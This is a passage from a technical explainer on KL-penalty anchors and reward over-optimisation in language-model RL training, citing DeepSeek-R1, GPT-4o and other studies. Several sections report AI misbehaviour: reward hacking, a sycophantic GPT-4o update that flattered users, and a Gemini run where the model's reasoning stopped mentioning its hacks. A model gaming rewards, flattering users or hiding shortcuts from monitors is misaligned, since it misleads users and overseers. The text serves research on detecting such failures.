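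DAPO kept other restraints. It still limited how much each update could raise a token's probability, although it loosened the limit from 20% to 28%, and it added a penalty for overlong answers. It also gave every token equal weight in the loss, partly because very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which the old weighting did too little to discourage. Even so, Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on validation problems. In the ARMOR experiments, validation accuracy likewise fell under an accurate reward.

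### Does reward training stay close to its starting point anyway?

Another argument for leaving out the anchor is that a policy trained on reward tends to stay near its starting point even without one. It learns from its own samples, so each update mostly shifts probability among outputs it already produces.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives a policy that uses A 75% of the time and B 25%, with a reverse KL of ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 from the starting model. Training on labels that all use method B gives an equally accurate policy with a reverse KL of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves the general result that, under idealised conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, reward training converges to the policy closest to the starting one among all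 those that always succeed.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, and others used GRPO with no KL penalty. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. The supervised models reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing much more of their earlier ability.

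To find out what predicted this forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues took a small network trained to classify images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. They counted any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. The forward KL from the starting model, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The same relationship held for both training methods. In the language models, KL on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

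When the researchers chose the correct labels that required the smallest KL, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reward training. The advantage of reward training therefore came from changing the model less, which training on suitable labels can also do.

Chen and colleagues also found that reward training caused less forgetting. The table shows percentage-point gains on the training task and average losses on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. A negative loss is an improvement. IFEval tests instruction-following, MMLU tests general knowledge, and Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

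| Model and training task | Fine-tuning, gain | Fine-tuning, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

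These GRPO runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.05, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to training on the policy's own current samples. Their evidence is that supervised training on correct answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, while training on new answers it wrote at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none.

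They are less convinced that KL explains forgetting. The correlation between the two was only 0.52 across their runs. When they trained a small Llama model on MMLU, training on a larger model's answers moved it further than training on its own answers (a KL of 48.4 against 39.3) but caused less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6). In a simulation, reward training also caused forgetting when the new task was far from what the policy already did.

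That last result puts the two arguments for dropping the anchor in tension. DAPO argues that the policy must move far from its starting point, while the argument from *RL's Razor* is that it will stay close, so a developer can't safely rely on both for the same run.

These experiments mainly tested whether models forgot how to do other tasks, so they don't show whether answers to the training task became less readable or less careful. The convergence theorem also doesn't protect against a faulty reward. In the earlier example with three summaries, the only policy with the highest possible reward always writes the exploit, so it is also the closest such policy to the starting model.

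### What DeepSeek had to repair

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that an accurate reward can leave some qualities unmeasured. Guo, Yang and colleagues trained it for 10,400 steps on a reward for correct answers in the right format, with only a weak KL penalty as an anchor (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025, peer-reviewed).

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions.

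To build R1, the developers returned to the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had corrected.
2. They trained it on correctness again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. They fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, figures given in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).
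4. They ran a final round of reward training, which combined answer checks with learned reward models.

The table shows percentage scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each stage of training. AlpacaEval compares the model's responses to general requests with another model's, and CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
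| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

After the first stage, the model was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker mathematics to the small number of examples. Later training restored the AIME score, but R1 never matched R1-Zero on CNMO or GPQA, which gives some support to the claim that supervised examples can limit a model's performance. None of these tests measures how readable the reasoning is, and R1-Zero's low IFEval score may reflect a skill it had never learned rather than one it lost.

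Language consistency declined during reward training. The reward added to counter this was the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. The earlier *DeepSeek-R1* preprint reports a test of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on the first-stage supervised examples. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning, so the supervised examples alone were not enough to preserve consistency. With the reward, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

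### When the starting model is too weak

R1-Zero began with a very capable base model. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, had less success with smaller ones. One of their tasks was a card game where the model combines four numbers to make 24. When they used reward training alone, or began it after very little supervised training, the reward could rise while the success rate stayed flat or low. They explain that a model that follows the task poorly gets low scores on nearly every attempt, which makes training unstable.

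They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 400 steps without a supervised stage. Accuracy on AIME 2024 barely changed, from 12.1% to 13.3%, while the model's safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 and its GPQA score from 33.9 to 15.2. In Chen and colleagues' reward-trained runs, average losses on other tasks, which included two safety tests, were small. Those runs began with instruction-tuned models, which may explain the difference. Neither study shows whether an anchor would have prevented the fall in safety.

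The results were better when reward training followed supervised training. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning examples lowered its average on six tests outside mathematics from 55.3 to 51.1, and further training with DAPO raised it to 54.6. So reward training without a KL penalty can recover performance lost through training on labels. In the card game, though, this recovery occurred only when reward training began with a model that solved roughly 40% to 80% of puzzles under the training rules.

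### Conditions for leaving the anchor out

The first condition is an accurate reward, and DeepSeek's practice reflects this. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero on checkable answers for 10,400 steps. In R1's final stage, they used learned preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward, they used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reward training.

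A model can also reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* describes how DeepSeek's developers addressed this in a later mathematics model. They used scores from human experts to train a second model to grade whole proofs, then rewarded the mathematics model for high grades. This reward covers the reasoning as well as the answer, but it reintroduces a learned reward that the policy might exploit.

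The starting model must also be good enough to succeed fairly often, and its use should be narrow. Untidy reasoning may not matter if another program reads only the final number, but it matters to a student who needs to follow the solution. A general assistant has many more qualities to preserve, and reward training for Kimi K2, a large general-purpose model, still included a label loss. The news summariser is a poor candidate for training without an anchor because ROUGE is a weak measure of quality and people read every word of the output.

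Finally, any unmeasured quality that declines should either matter little or be easy to restore. R1-Zero's language mixing was easy for readers to see and fairly easy to repair. Creating the supervised data for R1 took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero, although these figures leave out the annotators' work. If a summariser gradually became less accurate, the problem would be harder to repair, because its summaries could still read well and the developers might not notice.

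## How can a fall in unmeasured quality be detected?

The reward and KL curves that developers usually watch during training would not reveal a gradual loss of accuracy in a summariser. The reward curve measures only the proxy. In one run described in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The KL curve shows how far the policy has moved but not whether it has improved, and the legal model's accuracy fell while its KL was still tiny.

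*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines the problem as a failure during which every measurement in use looks normal. The blindness is structural if no available signal could reveal the failure, and incidental if a known check would have revealed it but nobody ran it. The paper's example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, a widely used training library. Part of its GRPO code used one average correction for a whole response where each token needed its own. The loss fell normally, and nobody noticed the bug until a contributor compared the code with DeepSeek's specification. Blindness to a loss of readability or accuracy is usually incidental, because people can test for either once they think to.

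### A length penalty that moved the problem

Reward models often overrate long answers, so developers sometimes penalize length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else such a penalty changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on general requests, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. For every 100 tokens in a response, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward. They ran each setting with four random seeds and used a model anchor with β = 0.02 in every run.

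They then gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each open question, the model also output a stated confidence, meaning a probability that its answer was right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped into ten bands by confidence. The last row gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

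| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Open-question accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answer more confident | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

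The penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But at the higher penalty, the model got far more open questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence. Training without the penalty had no such effect, so the penalty caused the damage. The KL curves did not reveal the problem, since they showed the policy staying close to its reference model.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, where correcting one bias pushes the policy towards another. They argue that reward models favour confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging. However, they did not measure whether the reward model favoured confidence in these runs. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so most of the overconfidence came from the fall in accuracy.

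The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at the higher penalty is wide (0.29 to 0.52), although it lies entirely below the interval for runs without the penalty (0.53 to 0.58). The experiment covered one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it, did not change significantly.

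### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of outputs, for example by counting how often it prefers the better of two answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can reliably distinguish a repair from a displacement, even if the testers know the true quality of every output in the set.

In a variant of their proof, each output has a length, a confidence and a quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. The three are unrelated in the test set, so the correction looks perfect there. The result of training depends on how they are related in the reference model's own outputs.

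Suppose they are normally distributed with variance 1 there, and let ρ be the correlation between length and quality. By the exponential formula for a model anchor, including length in the reward shifts average quality by ρ/β, and leaving it out removes that shift. Average confidence shifts in the same way, in proportion to its own correlation with length. The table shows the effect of the correction for four reference models, with β = 1 and no correlation between confidence and quality.

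| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful displacement |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test set, so each test-set score is also the same in every row.

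The proof relies on test outputs that differ from what the reference model would write. With samples from the reference model and a known β, a developer could weight each sample by e^(r/β) to estimate the trained policy's qualities in advance. That estimate is unreliable when the trained policy often produces outputs that the reference model rarely produces, as it does when an exploit dominates its outputs. Fixed tests still have some value. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation with policy results of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

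They recommend testing the trained model's own outputs for true quality and for several properties that the correction did not target. The test should start from at least two different models, use best-of-n or a short training run, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should not share the reward's criteria, because it would then tend to repeat the reward's mistakes. A clean result rules out displacement only among the properties measured. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found that none reported enough to establish that the bias had been repaired.

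They also retested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general requests, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and best-of-n compare answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of those four, the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

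### An update that users liked

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. An update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

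Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive user trial, began to withdraw it on 28 April, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision. In Bajaj's terms, the blindness was incidental, because OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy.

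The user trial was also a poor check on this reward. OpenAI's trials use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one partly measured what the new reward encouraged. If flattery earned more approval, it would have raised both the reward and the trial results. An immediate rating also can't capture harm that appears later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking a release on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good.

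### Shortcuts that the reasoning no longer mentioned

Developers can also make a check unreliable by training against it. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this text sometimes shows the model taking a shortcut to a high reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

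During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, so a monitor that counted such terms would have recorded a large improvement. But signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the 26% increase applies to the hacks themselves, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

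In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A KL penalty can apparently have a similar side effect. In experiments with openly available models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that those trained with the penalty still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the penalty kept the long reasoning text close to its original style, while the cheat required changing only a few tokens.

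### What should developers monitor?

For the news summariser, the simplest addition is a reserve metric, a quality measure not used in training. An obvious choice is a model that checks whether a summary's claims come from the article. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, compared a specialised model of this kind with general language models on 7,793 summaries that people had rated. The specialised model's scores correlated at 0.59 with the human ratings, while no general model exceeded 0.50.

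Two of the general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, although human raters agreed only 73%. Judge models may therefore share mistakes, so a second one can add less independent evidence than it seems to. If a judge model supplies the reward, a reserve metric of a different type is safer.

A reserve metric also needs enough examples. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 examples changed when the test grew to 500. For a model that is right half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 examples and 4 points with 500.

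Blind human comparison can reveal problems that no automatic score covers. Raters see summaries from the starting and trained models in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. About 385 independent comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within 5 points. Asking raters separately about readability, completeness and accuracy is more informative than asking for one overall preference. To judge accuracy, raters need to check the summary against the article. Gehrmann cites evidence that reinforcement learning can produce errors that people find harder to detect.

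The likelihood of held-out reference labels is easier to measure. The developer takes human summaries that played no part in training and computes their cross-entropy under the policy, without generating any text. A sharp rise in this loss means that the policy has become much less likely to write as people do, but the rise may be harmless. In the earlier example with three outputs, a model anchor of β = 0.2 raised true quality, yet the label loss rose from 0.68 to 1.01 because the policy wrote fewer mediocre summaries.

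The label loss can also stay almost flat while an exploit spreads. If an exploit goes from 1% to 10% of outputs and everything else shrinks in proportion, the loss for a whole 53-token summary rises by only 0.10, or about 0.002 per token. This check is therefore better at detecting lost good behaviour than new bad behaviour.

Diversity can collapse while average quality looks stable. Bajaj cites a study of deployed AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. A developer should compare several outputs for the same prompt and also compare outputs across different prompts. The second comparison would have exposed the stock hotel reviews in the BLEURT translation experiment and the repeated opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories. Neither comparison measures quality, since gibberish can be very diverse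 and some tasks have only one right answer.

Calibration matters when readers rely on how sure a model sounds. Calibration error should be paired with a measure of how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 41% of the time could state 41% confidence for every answer and have no calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help readers tell which answers were right. Both measures require questions with checkable answers, so the developer of a summariser would have to ask it about individual claims in the article.

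Finally, someone should read the outputs with the highest rewards, because training makes these outputs more common. This can begin before training. Suppose the starting model produces an exploit 1% of the time. A person who reads 50 random outputs has a 61% chance of seeing none. If the developer instead generates 1,000 outputs and sorts them by reward, about ten will be exploits, and they will be at the top if the reward overrates them enough.

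Reviewers who read only the top outputs would miss gradual changes in ordinary outputs and exploits that the starting model almost never produces, so they also need to read a random sample. They should judge the final output directly, because the model's reasoning may not mention a shortcut.

An automated search can suggest what to look for. Lamparth and colleagues cite one that used the reward model from their own experiment to score answers rewritten to add one feature at a time. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate features that a separate judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. The search did not test whether a trained policy would learn these features.

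### How a reserve metric wears out

A reserve metric stays independent only while it doesn't influence the model. If a team repeatedly uses it to choose between checkpoints or training settings, it becomes part of the optimisation, even though it never enters the training objective.

Part of the damage comes from the optimizer's curse. If 20 equally good checkpoints with a true accuracy of 50% each answer a different set of 500 questions, the highest score will be about 4 percentage points too high on average. If all the checkpoints answer the same questions, they share some of the error, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. A larger test set also reduces it.

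Adding more questions won't correct a bias in the metric. If a factuality checker scores vague summaries slightly too high, a team that keeps the highest-scoring run will tend to keep a vague one. When the next round starts from that run, the vagueness can build up. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole runs instead of single outputs. It usually makes the metric less reliable more slowly than direct training does, because a team makes far fewer choices than the thousands of updates in a run.

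Gehrmann recommends that researchers share methods for building reward models and evaluation metrics but keep the two separate, because a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. A team can apply the same separation to its own metrics by using some for routine decisions and saving at least one for a final check. If the team rejects a model because of that check and trains another, the check has influenced the result and is no longer fully independent. Testing on new articles would then remove any advantage gained from the old test questions, but only a different metric or fresh human judgements could expose a bias the old metric had all along.

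## How strong should the anchor be?

A reserve metric can show that an anchor was too weak or too strong, but only after a model has trained with it. The two main ways to choose the strength are to fix a weight before training or to use a rule that changes the weight during training. Every such rule still requires a person to choose some numbers.

### Fixed weights on existing text

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, used both kinds of anchor at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the objective was

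$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

The β term is a model anchor whose reference is a model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The γ term is a cross-entropy loss on text z from pretraining, when GPT-3 learned to predict ordinary text. It has the same form as a label anchor with λ = γ, but the pretraining text isn't a set of good answers to users' requests, so the γ term protects the model's general abilities more than the way it answers requests.

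OpenAI needed this term because reward training with γ = 0 made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP (answering questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text) and French-to-English translation. Mixing in pretraining text greatly reduced these losses, and human raters liked the model's outputs no less. It also worked better than raising β, probably because the β term compares the two models only on the prompts used in reward training, while the tests involved other kinds of text. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose β, γ and the source of the pretraining text by hand.

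*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model, describes a similar loss on high-quality examples that the developers selected by hand, which is closer to an ordinary label anchor. They wanted to keep the model from forgetting its best data and from specialising too much in the limited set of tasks that had rewards. They credit the loss with a substantial improvement across a broader range of tasks, but their description doesn't include its weight or a result without it.

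The rest of their objective makes this label loss more important than it may seem. For each sampled answer, training minimises

$$\left(r-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where r̄ is the average reward of the answers to that prompt and π_old is the policy that wrote them. The square is zero when the new probability equals the old one times e^((r − r̄)/τ). If one answer in four is right, right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and τ is 0.5, the target for the right answer is about 4.5 times its old probability. So τ works like β, but with a reference that moves every round. It limits each step and not the total distance, which leaves the label loss as the only term that refers to fixed examples of good behaviour.

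The text an anchor is computed on can matter as much as the anchor's weight. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, studied replay, which means continuing to train on old data while the model learns something new. They minimized the loss on the new task plus λ times the loss on the old data. The new task was supervised, with no reward, but the old-data term acts as an anchor. For the old-data loss, they used either cross-entropy on the old text or the forward KL from the original model's token probabilities to the new model's.

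In several tests, λ was 10. With that weight, a 205-million-parameter model learned from mathematical text and lost little of its ability to predict general text. Text the model had generated before the new training worked as well as real pretraining data, so this kind of anchor needs no human labels.

Marek and colleagues got different results when they taught Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, to a small Llama model. They didn't have Llama's pretraining data, so they tried text generated by the model itself and another model's pretraining data. The KL loss almost eliminated the fall in general-knowledge scores with either source, but cross-entropy on the other model's data made the fall worse than with no replay. They suggest that cross-entropy forced the model to learn an unfamiliar collection of text, while the KL loss only penalized changes in its predictions. Raising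 λ could therefore add to the damage when the labels are unsuitable.

They also found a limit that no choice of λ removes. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, had almost no spare capacity, so it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. Changing λ only changed how much English it lost for a given gain in Spanish. Larger models that had been trained less could learn the new material with much less forgetting.

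### Rules that adjust the strength during training

A fixed β does not fix how far the policy moves. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. The researchers therefore chose a target KL and let a controller change β. At each update it computes the relative error

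$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+K e_t),$$

where "clip" cuts off values outside the stated range and K sets how fast β responds. Suppose the target is 10 and K is 0.1. At a KL of 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At a KL of 20, the clipped error is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, so the policy can overshoot the target for some time.

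That delay can cause the reward to fall partway through training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run with adaptive control in which this happened after the policy had moved so far that the KL penalty dominated the reward.

Someone also has to choose the controller's target, which is the most important decision. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still searched for a good initial β between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers discarded every run that finished with a KL above 20 because, in their experience, such runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward. That cut-off suits their task and reward, but it would not have helped the legal model, whose accuracy fell at a far smaller KL.

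A target for the reward addresses over-optimisation more directly. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for the reward level at which quality peaks, then trained the policy to reach that level and stay there. In their most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to the starting model π₀ while the average of each reward R_i equals its threshold θ_i. Training maximises

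$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\sum_i\mu_i\,(R_i-\theta_i),\qquad \mu_i\leftarrow\mu_i-\eta\,(R_i-\theta_i),$$

where η is a step size. While a reward is below its threshold, its multiplier μ_i rises and the policy pursues that reward harder. Above the threshold μ_i falls, and it can become negative, so that further reward counts against the policy. In practice the researchers kept the effective multipliers between −1 and 1 for stability. With a single reward and a positive μ, the objective is equivalent to a model anchor with β = 1/μ, so the rule in effect learns β.

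In the three-output example, quality peaked near β = 0.28, where the average proxy reward was 0.57. A threshold of 0.57 would select that policy and give a quality of 0.688, compared with 0.636 for the reference model. A threshold 10% higher or lower would give about 0.66, roughly half the improvement.

Moskovitz and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in a real model. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for resembling the reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% gave worse results. Because the two rewards were correlated, fitting their thresholds jointly also worked better than finding each one separately. With the right pair, the method scored higher than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, and it held up better when they trained three times as long.

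However, finding the thresholds took ten preliminary runs and repeated measurements of quality. A search procedure could find them in one longer run, but it also needed repeated quality measurements. The quality score was an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety, and included no human ratings. Once a score has been used to set the thresholds, it can no longer serve as a reserve metric.

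Another rule uses the policy's own uncertainty. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on rewards and on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 at the same time. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy H, which is zero when the model always picks the same next token and grows as its choices become more varied. The weights are

$$w_{\mathrm{label}}=0.5\,e^{-H},\qquad w_{\mathrm{own}}=0.1\,e^{H}.$$

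The first weight applies to the cross-entropy on the solutions and the second to the policy's own correct answers. As H rises from 0.2 to 1, the first weight falls from 0.41 to 0.18 and the second rises from 0.12 to 0.27. An uncertain policy therefore learns less from the solutions, which limits disruption when they differ greatly from what it would write. When the policy has become very certain, the small second weight slows the loss of variety.

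With adaptive weights, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 59.1%. It fell to 55.1% when Fu and colleagues fixed the label weight at 1, and to 56.2% when they fixed the other weight at 1. But the adaptive label weight can never exceed 0.5, so fixing it at 1 raises the average strength as well as removing the adjustment. A fixed weight of 0.3 or 0.4 might have done just as well. Fu and colleagues also chose the constants 0.5 and 0.1 by hand. Entropy measures how varied the model's words are. It is low when a model has settled on an exploit, so it doesn't measure how much anyone knows about the quality of the answers.

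### Moving the reference model

A developer can change the anchor's reference policy instead of β. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) reset the reference to the current policy at regular intervals, usually every 200 training steps. In theory, k rounds of training at strength β, with a reset between rounds, are equivalent to one round at β/k, so resets should have no advantage over a smaller β.

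Their experiments on summarising Reddit posts contradict this. The experiments used a large reward model, as a stand-in for true quality, to compare each model's summaries with human ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model's summaries won.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 |
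| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Three of the four models improved by 7.9 to 16.1 points. For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed β matched the resets. Reducing β to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference worked better than a constant β, but not as well as the resets.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes, which the formula for the best policy leaves out. After a reset, the reward rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues, the policy settles where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward, and there the proxy reward model agreed better with the large one. The next round starts from that point and its anchor keeps the policy nearby, which a weaker anchor to the original model would not do.

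The advantage did not carry over reliably to general requests. Resets scored slightly above an ordinary KL penalty at 0.5 billion parameters (17.4% against 16.9%), slightly below it at 1.5 billion (27.1% against 27.6%) and further below it at 3 billion (49.2% against 52.8%). The researchers did better at all three sizes by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient, which steers the policy towards the same kind of flat region. That penalty's weight also has to be tuned, while resets still require choosing both R and β. For the Pythia models, the researchers searched β from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.10 without, so a good β for one method is a poor guide for the other.

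### Trying many strengths from one trained model

Training a large model once for each candidate strength is expensive. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to approximate many strengths from a single run with a model anchor. By the exponential formula, the best policy π_β satisfies

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

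Raising both sides to a power m turns the exponential into e^(mr/β), which is the factor for an anchor of strength β/m. Therefore

$$\pi_{\beta/m}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{m}.$$

The reward no longer appears in the formula, so only the two models are needed. Setting m = 0 gives the reference model and m = 1 gives the trained one. Setting m = 0.5 doubles the anchor's strength, and m = 2 halves it. In the three-output example, applying m = 2 to the policy for β = 0.2 gives probabilities of 0.515, 0.017 and 0.468, which are exactly those of the policy for β = 0.1.

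Nobody can apply this formula to every possible text, so the method applies it to one token at a time. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. The method combines the two models' logits as

$$m\,h_{\text{trained}}+(1-m)\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

and samples the next token from the result.

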